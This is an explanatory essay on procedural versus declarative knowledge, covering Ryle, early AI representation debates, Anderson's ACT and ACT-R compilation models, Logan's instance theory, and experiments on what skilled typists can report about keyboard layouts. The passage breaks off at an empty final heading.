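# Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Intelligent Systems, and Why Practised Knowledge Becomes Hard to Inspect and Revise

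## What the two kinds of knowledge are, and what it means to lose access to one

Declarative knowledge is held as statements that many processes can read, combine and change. Procedural knowledge is built into the operations that produce behaviour, and a person or machine shows it by performing. A route to work can take both forms. A newcomer slowly follows a written list of directions, such as left at the church, second exit at the roundabout, and right after the bridge. Some months later, the same person drives the route while talking to a passenger and may have trouble dictating the list.

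In his 1982 account of human skill, the psychologist John Anderson called the change from following a list of steps to acting from habit "knowledge compilation" (also the name of an unrelated technique in propositional logic). Similar changes occur in programs that build their own rules, and in language models whose training replaces steps they used to write out. The change usually increases speed. The common claim that knowledge also becomes inaccessible with use, so that its owner can no longer inspect or correct it, conflates several different things.

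### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction its best-known form, knowing how versus knowing that, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued against the view that acting intelligently means first considering a proposition and then applying it. Considering a proposition, he pointed out, is itself something people do well or badly, and if doing it well required first considering another proposition, and so on, nobody could ever begin. He also observed that a weak chess player can memorise every maxim a stronger one has to offer and still play stupidly, and that a witty person may be unable to cite a single rule for making a joke.

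Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, a position philosophers call intellectualism. They argue that to know how to ride a bicycle is to know of some way of riding that it is a way for oneself to ride, and to grasp that way practically, as something to do. Schwartz and Drayson, in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, divide the evidence in the debate into semantic and scientific. Stanley and Williamson's evidence is mostly semantic. For example, "she knows how to get home" has the same grammar as "she knows where to turn", which reports knowledge of a fact. They answered the regress by saying that people can act on a proposition they know without a separate act of considering it. Someone who knows that turning the doorknob and pushing will open the door can just do it, without first considering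 that proposition.

The weak spot is the word "practically". Someone who has read a cycling manual but never sat on a bicycle can know, as a cyclist does, that a particular method is a way to ride. The difference between the two then looks a lot like the ability Ryle had in mind. But the doorknob reply matters more here than the outcome of the debate. If people can act on a proposition they never formulate, calling a skill propositional does not settle whether its owner can put it into words. A driver's habit might be knowledge that the route goes left at the church, even if the driver cannot say so.

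### The dispute in early artificial intelligence

*Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy*, a reading list kept at the University at Buffalo, begins with Ryle and goes directly to computer science, where the distinction became a choice about how to build systems.

The case for storing knowledge as statements came first. In a December 1958 talk, published as *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which would hold its information as sentences of formal logic and act on what it could deduce from them. In his example, the program is told that a traveller is at a desk at home, that the car is also at home, and that the airport is in the same county. From this it should work out that the traveller needs to walk to the car and drive to the airport. A user could improve the program's behaviour just by adding a sentence, while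 knowing almost nothing about how it worked internally. McCarthy thought a program had to be capable of being told something before it could be capable of learning it. A note on his website describes the paper as probably the first to use logic to represent information in a computer's memory, whereas earlier work had used logic only as a program's subject matter.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, by contrast, tended to favour the procedural view. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert argued that intelligence depends on using a large amount of varied knowledge procedurally, and that a few uniform principles would not be enough.

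Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that took English instructions about a table of toy blocks. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974), which he gave in Tokyo, he described formal logic and ordinary programs as opposite extremes. A logical system relies on one general procedure that searches for proofs. Given that Fido is a dog and that every dog has an owner, it can answer whether anyone owns Fido, though nobody wrote a routine for that question. Each fact is independent, so a user can add another without worrying about the rest. The drawback is the time the search takes. Winograd estimated that doubling the number of facts squared the running time, and that existing systems could usually handle fewer than a hundred facts, often fewer than ten.

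In an ordinary program, the programmer has decided in advance when to use each piece of knowledge. The machine spends no time searching for what is relevant, and a well-structured program can grow large without slowing down. But a change to one subroutine may disrupt every other routine that calls it, and the program does only what its author planned for. Winograd's numbers describe the theorem provers of 1974 and are long out of date, but the trade-off does not depend on them.

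Winograd returned to the subject in a 1975 chapter, "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy". He argued that statements are economical, since one statement can serve many uses, and easy to change, while procedures offer speed and control. A blog essay, *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), reproduces several of the passages on procedures. Winograd thought some knowledge, such as how to build a stack of blocks, is most naturally written as a program that does the task. He thought the same of playing games and proving geometry theorems, which look much less like manual skills. His main reason was what he called second-order knowledge, or knowledge about how to use other knowledge. A chess player needs the rules and also some sense of which line to look at first. Winograd allowed that such advice could in theory be written as statements, but he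 thought this was extremely hard to do apart from the particular reasoning process that will use it.

### The same fact in either form

Winograd's lectures also hold a small demonstration that one fact can take several forms. The fact is that if one block is on a second, and the second is on a third, then the first is on the third (with "on" taken loosely, to include resting on something in between). In logic it is a single formula:

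∀x, y, z: On(x, z) ∧ On(z, y) → On(x, y)

In Planner, a programming language of the period designed to bridge logic and ordinary programs, the fact becomes a recipe for establishing that X is on Y: find some Z that X is on, then establish that Z is on Y. In the production systems that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed at Carnegie Mellon, it becomes a production rule, which is an IF-THEN rule that acts when its condition matches entries in working memory, the small store of information the system is currently using. Here the condition is a pair of entries such as "A is on B" and "B is on C", and the action adds "A is on C" to working memory.

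All three give the right answer about the stack, but a general reasoner can also run the formula backwards. If B is on C and A is not on C, it can infer that A is not on B. The recipe and the production rule will never produce that conclusion, although anyone who reads them on paper can draw it at once. The programmer would have to write another rule for it.

There is some dispute about what such cases imply for the philosophers' question. In his book *Know How* (2011), Stanley discussed a similar example from the psychologists Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner. A machine can store the statement that all humans are mortal and consult it when it encounters a new human, or it can run a routine that marks each new human as mortal. Both methods produce the same statement, and Stanley concluded that artificial intelligence's procedural/declarative distinction has no bearing on whether knowing how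 has a content that can be true or false. *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* objects that a procedure can equally end in an action, such as stacking blocks, which is neither true nor false, and that Winograd was clearly writing about different forms of knowledge.

The objection is right about actions. But Winograd's talk of forms supports the view that the distinction concerns how a system stores its knowledge and which processes can read it there, which is a more modest claim than that there are two kinds of content. The question of access requires no more than this, and the view leaves room for mixtures. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, had already called for a closer connection between the factual and procedural parts of thought. A review of *Representation and Understanding*, the volume that contained Winograd's chapter, describes the chapter's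 second half as an attempt to combine the two in a hierarchy of object descriptions, with procedures attached to the objects for operating on them.

### Weights, fine-tuning and written steps

Programmers do not write rules of this sort into a neural network. The network passes an input through layers of simple arithmetical units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the network produces the desired outputs, and everything the network has learned is stored in the weights. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. It changes the same numbers, so it can alter behaviour without adding any statement that someone could look up.

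Language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text, can also write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. These steps are called a chain of thought. The model uses the steps it has already written to produce the next one, so they serve as a kind of working memory that people can read.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses three grades from the philosopher Martin Davies to describe what lies in a model's weights. Explicit knowledge is a stored rule or statement that the system retrieves and uses, such as a database entry giving Paris as the capital of France. Mere conformity means only that the system's behaviour fits a rule, which implies nothing further about the system. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and fit equally well the rule that they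 have slit pupils. Tacit knowledge is the middle grade, in which the rule is not written down anywhere in the system but describes an internal structure that causes the behaviour. Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that large language models can, but regards the evidence that some do as preliminary.

Some systems are hard to classify as declarative or procedural because the answer depends on whether we judge them by what they can say or by how they store what they know. A language model can write that Paris is the capital of France, which suggests declarative knowledge, but it doesn't store a list of such statements. It stores numbers that produce the right word, which looks more like procedural knowledge.

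### Three tests of access

A system's knowledge is accessible to reasoning when the system can report it, use it as a premise in a new task, and correct it when told that it is wrong.

The driver example illustrates all three tests. For the test of report, a friend asks for the list of turnings. To pass, the driver has to report the knowledge they actually use on the road, and a fluent answer could instead come from a remembered map or a guess at a sensible route. The driver might also recover the list by imagining the drive and noting each turn, in which case access returns on demand but takes some time. For the test of use in a new task, the driver might have to plan the journey home or work out whether the route passes a chemist. For the test of correction, someone mentions over dinner that the bridge has closed and that the way now goes past the school. The driver fails this test by agreeing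 and repeating the change accurately, but still driving to the bridge the next morning.

That last driver can state the correction but hasn't changed the habit. People who call practised knowledge "inaccessible" often don't say whether they mean it is hard to state or hard to correct. Ryle's weak chess player can recite every maxim but cannot apply them. A driver who could never dictate the route may still follow a passenger who says "not here, the next one".

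An outsider's ability to inspect a system's rules is separate from the system's own ability to inspect them. Budding notes that an observer with the source code can sometimes read the rules of a symbolic program directly, while finding a rule in a neural network takes a good deal of interpretation. But a program that can only match and fire its rules cannot examine them, even if they are written in plain English in a file that any programmer can open.

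### Five causes of lost access

When knowledge fails one of these tests, at least five different things may have happened.

- The unused statement is forgotten. The driver once knew the list by heart, stopped needing it, and lost it in the way people lose old telephone numbers. The habit did not push the list out. It only removed the occasions for rehearsing it.
- The procedure is in a form the reasoner cannot read. The knowledge is present and works every morning, but the processes that produce speech and plans have no way into it. Time and disuse have nothing to do with this one.
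- The reasons were never stored with it. The driver can state the route perfectly and cannot say why it avoids the high street. Perhaps there were roadworks when somebody first wrote the list. The roadworks end, and the detour goes on for years, since nothing in the list would tell anyone that it has lost its point.
- Only the cue it was learned with can retrieve it. At the junction the driver knows which way to go. Asked about the same junction in a kitchen, the driver draws a blank, and the knowledge looks lost until somebody supplies the cue.
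- It never existed as a statement. The driver learned the way by following a colleague's car. There is nothing to recover, and any list the driver now produces is a new piece of work, a description of the habit made from outside.

Practice is responsible for only some of these five causes. It can let a statement be forgotten, build a procedure that other processes cannot read, and perhaps tie knowledge more tightly to its usual cue. It is not the cause when nobody recorded the reasons or ever made the statement. The remedies also differ. Rehearsal would have preserved the forgotten list, but it could not supply the missing reasons, which somebody had to write down at the start. Several causes can act together, and they are hard to distinguish from the outside because in each case a competent performer cannot state the knowledge. The cases that follow, from Anderson's theory of 1982 to language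 models of 2026, show which of the five occur.

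## Dialling a telephone number: how the ACT theory turns facts into rules

In John Anderson's ACT theory, a learner starts with facts and no procedure for using them. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, Anderson (1982) wanted to explain the three stages of skill learning that the psychologist Paul Fitts had described in 1964. In the cognitive stage, learners manage a rough version of the skill and often rehearse the instructions aloud. In the associative stage, they gradually find and correct their errors and stop rehearsing. In the autonomous stage, they keep getting faster, often indefinitely.

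Anderson accepted the description but thought nobody had explained it. His explanation was a computer model called ACT, which has one store for facts and another for production rules. Only rules can act, or "fire", and a rule's action might press a key, set a new goal or add another fact. When several rules match the contents of working memory, ACT gives priority to those with more specific conditions, so it applies a rule for the plural of "man" instead of the general rule that adds an s. It also gives priority to stronger rules, where strength is a number that grows each time a rule succeeds.

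In ACT's terms, a learner works from facts during Fitts's cognitive stage, and those facts turn into rules during the associative stage. By the autonomous stage the rules exist, and further practice makes them faster and better targeted.

### Working from the facts

Anderson claimed that knowledge of a new subject always starts out as facts. The learner already has general rules, such as rules for working through a list of exercises or trying one method after another. In a process he called interpretation, these rules treat the new facts as data, as an interpreter program reads code and carries it out line by line.

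Anderson's main example came from school geometry. A textbook introduced proofs in two columns, with statements on the left and a reason for each on the right. It listed the acceptable kinds of reason (something given in the problem, a definition, a postulate or an already proved theorem) but gave no procedure for finding the right one. Three high school students read this and did the first exercise with some success. Anderson showed that 21 general rules, none of them about geometry, were enough to produce sensible behaviour from the same text. One rule sets the goal of finding a reason for the current line. Another picks the first method on the textbook's list, and others check whether the line is among the givens and, if it isn't, move on to the next method.

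Two of the students also mistakenly thought a postulate justified a line whenever its conclusion looked like that line, and ignored the postulate's conditions. All three needed extra teaching, which Anderson believed gave them more facts for their general rules to use.

Anderson saw ease of correction as a good reason for a learning system to begin with facts. A learner can mark a false statement as false and disregard it, but a faulty rule controls behaviour directly and is much harder to correct. He imagined telling a gullible child that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. If the child stored this as a fact, it would soon lead to contradictions and the child would discard it. But a production rule with the same content would mark every goal as achieved as soon as the child formed it, so the child would never try to do anything again.

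Interpretation is slow, though. General rules have to suit many tasks, so each one does very little, and the learner has to fetch every relevant fact from long-term memory and keep it in working memory. Anderson's students kept repeating themselves because they lost intermediate results and had to work them out again.

### One student, five problems apart

According to the side-angle-side postulate, two triangles are congruent (the same size and shape) if two sides and the angle between them match. Anderson recorded a student thinking aloud while working on the first problem that needed the postulate. The student suspected it was relevant, paused several times, and went back to reread it. He found one pair of matching sides, then noticed that the triangles shared a side, which gave him the second pair. He couldn't see why the problem mentioned two right angles, so he read the postulate again.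 He eventually realised that all right angles are congruent, which gave him the matching angle.

He then solved four more problems, two of them with the same postulate. On the next problem that needed it, he said he would take a guess "right off the top of my head" and named the postulate almost immediately.

Anderson pointed to three changes. The student was faster. He no longer recited the postulate, which Anderson took as evidence that he had stopped calling it into working memory. He also seemed to match the whole postulate in a single step, whereas before he had looked for each side and angle separately.

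This is a good illustration but weak evidence, since it comes from one student and two problems. The student also remarked the second time that "there is only one of two". The exercises followed a section that taught two postulates, side-angle-side and side-side-side, so he may have known from how textbooks work that the answer had to be one or the other. That could explain some of his speed.

### Mary's number

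Knowledge compilation, the process that turns facts into rules, has two parts. Composition merges rules that fire one after another into a single rule with the same effect. Proceduralisation writes a fact into a rule, so that using the rule no longer requires looking up the fact. Anderson explained both with the example of a telephone number, because there were reports of people who could dial a familiar number but had lost all other access to it.

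Suppose Mary's number is 432-2815. Someone who has just learned it can dial it using two rules that work for any number:

- **P1:** IF the goal is to dial some number, and D1 is its first digit, THEN dial D1.
- **P2:** IF the goal is to dial some number, and D1 was the last digit dialled, and D2 comes after D1, THEN dial D2.

P1 dials the 4. P2 then fires six times, once for each remaining digit, and all the while the person has to hold the number in working memory. Composition merges P1 with the first use of P2:

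- **P1&P2:** IF the goal is to dial some number, and D1 is its first digit, and D2 comes after D1, THEN dial D1 and then D2.

This saves a step, but the rule still works for any number and still needs the digits in working memory. Proceduralisation removes that need. When the person dials Mary's number, D1 is always 4 and D2 is always 3. ACT puts those digits into the rule and drops the two conditions that looked them up:

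- **P1&P2\*:** IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 4 and then 3.

With more practice, the same two processes produce a rule for the whole number:

- **P\*:** IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815.

The first attempt takes seven rule firings. If ACT merges neighbouring pairs after every attempt, the second takes four (three merged pairs and one rule left over), the third takes two, and the fourth takes one. In general, if the task starts with N firings and each round of composition leaves a proportion a of them, N·a^n remain after n rounds. With N = 7 and a = ½, this gives 7, 3.5, 1.75 and 0.875, which round up to the counts above. Anderson allowed that a could be above ½ if ACT sometimes fails to merge two rules, or below ½ if it can merge more than two at once.

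Composition explains why the geometry student becomes faster and matches in a single step, and proceduralisation explains why he stops reciting. Proceduralisation also frees working memory for other things, which would help to explain how a driver can follow a familiar route while holding a conversation.

Rules can fire one after another by accident. A child doing sums might hear footsteps halfway through and infer that the teacher is coming, but a rule that combined footsteps with addition would be useless. Anderson therefore proposed that ACT should merge only rules linked by their goals, and that it could do so even if an unrelated rule fired between them.

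### From halving to the power law of practice

N·a^n is an exponential formula, in which every round removes the same fraction of what is left. If each attempt at a task brought another round, people would improve far more quickly than they do. Measured improvement usually follows the power law of practice:

T = X + A·P^(−b)

Here T is the time a task takes, P is the number of practice trials, X is the fastest time the person could reach, and A is the time that practice can remove. The exponent b sets how quickly times fall and is almost always between 0 and 1. If X is close to zero and b is 0.5, halving the time takes four times as much practice, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original amount. Researchers have found the same pattern in motor skills, problem solving and reading upside-down text.

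To reconcile the two formulas, Anderson considered the number of rule firings separately from the time each one takes.

The number of firings falls more slowly than N·a^n suggests because of working memory. A merged rule can fire only if working memory holds everything in its condition at once, and conditions grow as rules merge. Anderson assumed that each further round multiplies the memory required by some constant H, so that i rounds require an amount proportional to H^i. Practice also increases how much of the task a person can keep active, but only in proportion to P^r, where r is less than 1. Setting these equal gives:

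H^i ∝ P^r, so i = (r / log H)·log P + a constant

The number of rounds therefore grows with the logarithm of practice. As an invented example, suppose each round halves the steps in a 64-step task, and the rounds come after 4, 16 and 64 trials, leaving 32, 16 and 8 steps. At those points the number of steps is 64·P^(−½), where P is the number of trials, so repeated halving has produced a power law.

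Each firing takes less time with practice because rules get stronger, and ACT selects strong rules faster. If a rule's strength equalled its number of past uses, P, selection time would fall as 1/P. But people forget. If the benefit of each practice trial fades with its age t as t^(−d), total strength grows roughly as P^(1−d), and selection time falls as P^(−(1−d)). On this account, measured exponents are usually well below 1 because people forget.

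Total time is the number of firings multiplied by the time per firing. If we ignore their minimum values, both follow power laws, so their product is also a power law, whose exponent is the sum of their exponents.

Anderson and his colleague David Neves tested this on three people, who gave reasons for the lines of ten-line proofs in an invented logic. The screen showed only the current line, so they had to ask the computer for any earlier line or postulate. The experimenters used the number of requests to estimate the number of rule firings. The first problem took about 25 minutes. After 90 problems, or roughly ten hours of practice, the participants often finished in under two minutes. The number of requests fell as a power of practice with an exponent of −0.346, and the time per request fell with an exponent of −0.198. Total time is the product of the two, so its exponent is their sum,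 −0.544, which gives a little over two minutes for the ninetieth problem.

The fit is impressive for such a small experiment, but it depends on the ratio of rule firings to requests staying constant. Anderson accepted that someone could challenge this assumption. He also knew the shape of the curve beforehand and was looking for assumptions that would produce it. The result shows that his theory is compatible with the power law, but other theories might be too.

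### What the finished rule gives up

P\* dials only Mary's number. The two original rules could dial any number the person had in mind, including one they had just heard for the first time.

Compiled sequences can also lose their safety checks. Someone following instructions that include pulling a lever can stop to consider whether pulling it today is a bad idea. Once pulling the lever is part of a compiled sequence, many of those checks are gone. Anderson thought this was one reason for people to compile gradually, since they can still catch a missing check while working partly from the facts. He connected this with the folk wisdom that pilots make most of their mistakes at an intermediate stage of learning.

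Practice can also block a better solution, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins, who demonstrated it in the 1940s, gave students a series of geometry problems in which they had to show two angles were equal by first proving two triangles congruent. He then gave them a problem with a much shorter solution, because the angles were vertical angles (the opposite angles formed where two lines cross), which are always equal. The practised students tended to prove the triangles congruent anyway. Students who hadn't done the earlier problems were much more likely to use the short proof.

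Anderson's explanation depends on how ACT chooses between rules. At first ACT applies the vertical-angle rule, because its condition is more specific than that of the rule that begins the triangle proof. Practice then merges four steps of the triangle proof into one rule with a long condition. Neither rule's condition is now more specific, because they test for different things, so ACT chooses the stronger rule. This may be the merged rule, because it has had more recent practice. Anderson thought this was a side effect of a sensible preference for methods that have just worked several times, since they will usually work again.

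The effect appears after about half a dozen problems, but people need hundreds of trials in laboratory tasks to learn to recognise a fixed set of letters automatically. Anderson inferred that composition is fast and proceduralisation slow, perhaps because building a rule for a specific case makes little sense until that case has come up many times.

In this model, another rule fires before the vertical-angle rule can. The vertical-angle rule is still intact and readable, so none of the five causes of lost access applies.

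The same could happen if Mary changed her number. Anderson doesn't discuss this case, but his theory suggests that the person could learn the new number as soon as they were told it, recite it correctly, and still dial 432-2815, because P\* is ready to fire before the new digits reach working memory. ACT adds a small fixed amount to a rule's strength after each success and makes a larger, proportional cut after an error. P\* would therefore lose strength only when it produced a wrong number, though a few such errors would weaken it considerably.

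### Whether the fact disappears

Forming P\* leaves the original fact in memory. Anderson explicitly rejected the idea that the telephone number moves out of memory and into the fingers. He thought the few people who could dial a number but not recall it had probably stopped using the fact and forgotten it in the ordinary way.

The original, general rules also remain. Anderson used this to explain experiments in which people decide whether a letter belongs to a set they have memorised. Beginners take longer when the set is larger, because they have to keep the whole set active in working memory. This difference shrinks as they practise with the same set. In ACT, practice creates a separate rule for each letter, such as one that answers "yes" to A. These rules run alongside the general ones, and whichever finishes first gives the answer. As the letter rules get stronger, they finish first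 more often, so the size of the set matters less.

Forgetting explains why the fact is gone, but not why the person can't read the digits off P\*, which contains all seven. To explain that, ACT needs the further assumption that production rules "can only act, and cannot be inspected themselves", as Taatgen (1999) put it in *A Model of Learning Task-specific Knowledge for a new Task*. The person can dial the number but can't recite it, both because the fact has faded through disuse and because the processes behind speech can't read the rule that replaced it. They might still recover the number by dialling it and watching which keys they press.

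Taatgen built a model that shows what this restriction prevents. The model can store the same rule either as a fact that other rules interpret or as a production rule. For example, it could store the counting rule "find the number that follows the current one, and make that the new count" as a fact. Other rules can then read it and adapt it to count letters instead of digits. If it leads to an error, they can create a modified copy and try that. The production version gives the same answers in one step instead of several, but other rules cannot adapt it or create a modified copy.

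Taatgen used the model to schedule jobs for two workers and had it print a commentary as it went. On its first problem, it checked details such as whether any job had to come earlier and how many hours a worker had left. By the tenth, much of this commentary had disappeared and the model mostly listed jobs. This resembles the geometry student's silence on his later problem. But it would be circular to treat it as evidence that people can't inspect their compiled knowledge, because ACT's designers built in that restriction.

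### Production compilation

Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, report that Anderson later abandoned knowledge compilation because there was too little empirical evidence for it and because the model had too many opportunities to learn faulty rules, some of which made it loop endlessly or stop too early. ACT and Soar, a program with a comparable mechanism called chunking, also tended to build larger and larger rules, which took too much computation to match.

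ACT-R, the successor to ACT, uses a simpler mechanism called production compilation. It merges two rules that fire in sequence and, in the same step, builds the content of any fact retrieved between them into the new rule. The main restriction is that no rule may retrieve more than one fact. In Taatgen and Lee's example, the older mechanism could have learned a rule that adds any three numbers in one step, which people generally can't do however much they practise. Production compilation can learn only specific cases, such as a rule that answers 6 when the goal is to add 1, 2 and 3.

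New rules gradually replace the rules they came from. Taatgen (2000), in *Proceduralization in ACT-R*, proposed giving each new rule a handicap, so that it replaces its parent only after it has worked better in use. In his worked example, the new rule is slightly better than its parent but is chosen only about 27 per cent of the time at first, and it replaces the parent almost completely after about 160 uses.

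Taatgen and Lee tested the mechanism on a simplified air traffic control game. Planes join a queue about every seven seconds, and the player has to move them through three holding levels and land them before they run out of fuel. Wind and ground conditions determine which runways each type of plane can use. Their model started with the instructions stored as facts and with general rules for following instructions. Two of the facts were that landing a plane begins with a look at Hold Level 1 and that Hold Level 1 is at the bottom left of the screen. After some practice, the model had a rule that led directly from the goal of landing a plane to moving its eyes to the bottom left.

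This rule no longer mentions Hold Level 1. If someone rearranged the screen, the rule would send the model's eyes to the wrong corner, and nothing in it would indicate what the model was looking for. The reason for the action is still among the original facts, but it isn't part of the rule.

Taatgen and Lee compared the model with 65 college students over ten sessions of ten minutes each, and kept all of ACT-R's adjustable settings at their defaults. They measured the fit with r², which is 1 when the model's results rise and fall exactly in step with people's. The r² was 0.97 for the number of planes landed, 0.98 for the time taken to land a plane, 0.91 for bringing a plane in from the queue, and 0.87 for individual keystrokes.

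These values are high, but r² measures whether two curves have the same shape and ignores any constant gap between them. The model scored 0.91 even though it was slower than the students at bringing in planes after the first session. Two sets of times that both fall steeply and then level off will also tend to match well, whatever caused the improvement. At the start, the model landed more planes than the students did. Taatgen and Lee think this is because it had all the necessary facts and a reasonable strategy from the beginning. The students had to discover some of this as they played.

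The model changed its strategy without being programmed to. It began by bringing in one plane at a time and landing it. As it got faster, it started to fill the lowest holding level with planes that were ready to land. Other researchers had described the same change in people.

Production compilation can also produce broad rules. In Taatgen's article *Production Compilation: A versatile cognitive mechanism*, a model of a child learning English uses a general strategy of copying the pattern of a retrieved example. It retrieves the example of "work" becoming "worked" and applies the pattern to "walk". When ACT-R compiles this strategy with this example, it produces a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb.

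### Logan's alternative: practice as remembered cases

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that practice builds up memories of individual answers rather than compiling facts into rules. A beginner works out each answer using some general method and stores the result as a separate memory. When the same problem comes up again, the person can try to remember the answer while also working it out, and uses whichever answer comes first. Eventually there are so many stored cases that memory is always faster, and performance is then automatic. Children, for instance, first add small numbers by counting and later know the sums by heart.

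This theory also predicts the power law. Each new case gives memory another chance to produce a quick answer, but the hundredth adds much less than the second. Logan also predicted that response times would become less variable with practice, following a power curve with the same exponent as the average time. This prediction is a harder test because a theory could easily get the average right and the variability wrong.

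According to Logan, practice leaves the original method unchanged. Adults who know that 7 and 5 make 12 can still count it out on their fingers. If they can't describe how they reached the answer, it may be because they remembered it and so took no steps, rather than because the steps are hidden in a rule they can't inspect.

Both theories predict the power law, so it can't show which is right. Logan relied more on evidence about transfer. If practice improves a general method, it should help as much with new items as with familiar ones, but if it only adds cases, it should help little with new ones. Experiments with fixed sets of items support the second prediction. Practice improves people's responses to the items they trained on, but not to other items, or even to the same items under a new rule.

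Logan counted Anderson's theory among those that predict broad transfer, which is only partly fair. Composition produces general rules, but proceduralisation produces rules as narrow as any stored case. P\* works only for dialling Mary, and Anderson explained the letter experiments with one rule for each letter. The evidence on transfer is therefore much less of a problem for Anderson's theory, which includes both processes, than for a theory with composition alone.

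Improvement on new problems is harder for Logan to explain. The geometry student's later problem had a different diagram and different given facts, so remembering the first answer would not have been enough. The student might have remembered something smaller, such as the fact that side-angle-side had worked when a problem gave two sides and an angle, but a memory that applies to any suitable diagram is quite close to a rule.

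ACT-R has since incorporated both ideas. Taatgen notes that it automatically stores completed goals as facts and can retrieve them to answer a repeated problem, much as Logan described. Production compilation can then turn a stored case into a rule. In an example from Taatgen and Lee, a player remembers successfully landing a DC-10 on the short runway, and practice turns this memory into a rule that always lands DC-10s there. The rule is too general, because the short runway is suitable only in certain conditions. While the landing was still a memory, other rules could have retrieved it and compared it with the current weather, but the compiled rule skips that comparison.

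## Typists, golfers and amnesic patients: what skilled people can report

On Anderson's account, a skilled typist once knew the keyboard as a set of facts, such as R being next to E, and practice built those facts into rules. Typists who can't describe the keyboard would then have lost knowledge they once had. Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, measured how much typists can say about the layout and tried to find out whether they had ever known more.

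### Letters on a blank keyboard

A hundred students and local residents took a short typing test, then had 80 seconds to write the letters in their places on a blank keyboard. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), they typed 72 words a minute on average, or about six keystrokes a second, with 94 per cent accuracy. On the blank keyboard, they correctly placed an average of 15 letters out of 26. According to a press account quoted in The Dish's *Keyboard Consciousness* (2013), they put another 22 per cent of the letters in the wrong place and left the rest out.

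Fifteen letters is much better than guessing, since someone who filled in the keyboard at random would get about one right, but it is far too few to type with. The time limit allowed about three seconds a letter, so slow recall might explain some of the gaps, though it explains the misplaced letters poorly.

Snyder and colleagues ran two more experiments with different tests and still found the typists' knowledge incomplete and inaccurate. One tested recognition. In the other, typists saw a highlighted key and had to name its letter. According to the press account, they were right on the first try about 55 per cent of the time, or just over 65 per cent if they could mime typing the key. Those figures are second-hand, but later work also suggests that movement helps people to answer.

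### Whether typists ever knew the layout

In the last experiment, 24 skilled QWERTY typists took a touch-typing tutorial for the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. Once they were reasonably proficient, they filled in a blank Dvorak keyboard and placed an average of 17 letters correctly. Snyder and colleagues found no difference in how well the typists knew the two layouts, although the typists had spent about two hours with Dvorak and about 12 years with QWERTY.

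The typists knew no more about the keyboard they had only just learned than about the familiar one. If practice gradually removed the facts, they should have known more about the new one. Gordon Logan, who supervised the study and whose theory of remembered cases competes with Anderson's, concluded that we can't know the layout "because we don’t consciously learn how to do it in the first place".

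Logan's conclusion goes further than the evidence. After two hours, people could place about two-thirds of the Dvorak letters, so they had evidently learned many positions as facts. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that people don't start with complete knowledge of the layout and then lose part of it. It also involved only 24 people, all of whom could already type, and a child with a first keyboard might learn differently.

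How people learn to type probably also affects how well they remember the keyboard layout. Logan recalled that when he was a boy, one of the first assignments in a typing class was to memorise it. The researchers think that people now learn informally, by trial and error, when they are very young. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much* points out, beginners find the keys by sight, so they have little reason to remember where each one is. Typists of Logan's generation who can't fill in the keyboard may have forgotten a layout they once memorised, while students today may never have memorised it.

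ACT is consistent with the student's case if a fact only has to pass through working memory. The beginner sees where the R is and moves a finger there, and compilation turns this into a rule. But then the typist never had a lasting statement of the key's position to forget, so typing is a poor example of people losing the ability to state what they know.

### The same keys without a word to type

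The Vanderbilt typists could see the letters on the keys while they typed, so the typing test may have overstated their procedural knowledge of the keyboard. Stockner, Mazzoni and Ianì (2024), in *Exploring the Discrepancy between Explicit and Implicit Keyboard Memory*, repeated the comparison with the labels hidden. They asked 20 young adults in Italy to locate letters, shown one at a time, on a blank keyboard. The participants had about six minutes for the 21 letters of the Italian alphabet, far longer than the Vanderbilt typists had, but located only 46 per cent of them. About half their errors were nowhere near the right key. The participants then typed two short texts without visible labels and scored 83 per cent.

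So typists can still type letters more accurately than they can report where the keys are, even when they can't see the letters. But Stockner and colleagues also looked at 20 similar people from an earlier experiment, who had typed isolated letters on an unlabelled keyboard. These people hit the right key only 55 per cent of the time. Without a word to type, people seem to find keys only slightly more accurately than they can report where the keys are.

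The comparison is exploratory and spans two experiments. The text score also counts words without errors, while the other typing score counts single letters. But one wrong letter makes a whole word count as wrong, so the text score should, if anything, understate how well people typed the texts.

Stockner and colleagues suggest that each letter helps to trigger the next, much as one passage of a piano piece leads the player into another. They mention a pianist who recalled a newly learned passage better by playing it than by writing it down. If they are right, much of what a typist has learned is links between letters, and a question about a single key lacks the cue that would normally retrieve the answer.

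An older explanation, from Logan and his colleague Matthew Crump, is that typing has two loops. The outer loop deals with language and passes words to the inner loop, which turns them into keystrokes. The outer loop has no access to how the inner loop does this, so the typist can't say where the keys are. If so, key positions are a clear case of knowledge in a form the reasoner cannot read.

The separation does not seem complete, though. Ianì, Stockner and Mazzoni (2023), in *Explicit and implicit memory for the Qwerty keyboard*, found that people located fewer letters while doing a tapping task with their hands and arms. People did no better when they pointed to the key than when they answered verbally. The researchers concluded that people partly rely on mentally simulating the movement, like the driver who imagines the route.

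In the 2024 experiment, more accurate typists also tended to locate more letters, with a correlation of 0.55. The Vanderbilt study had found no such relationship. The newer experiment had 20 participants, too few to settle whether the relationship exists, but hiding the labels made it a better test of typists' motor knowledge.

### Skill without a memory of practising

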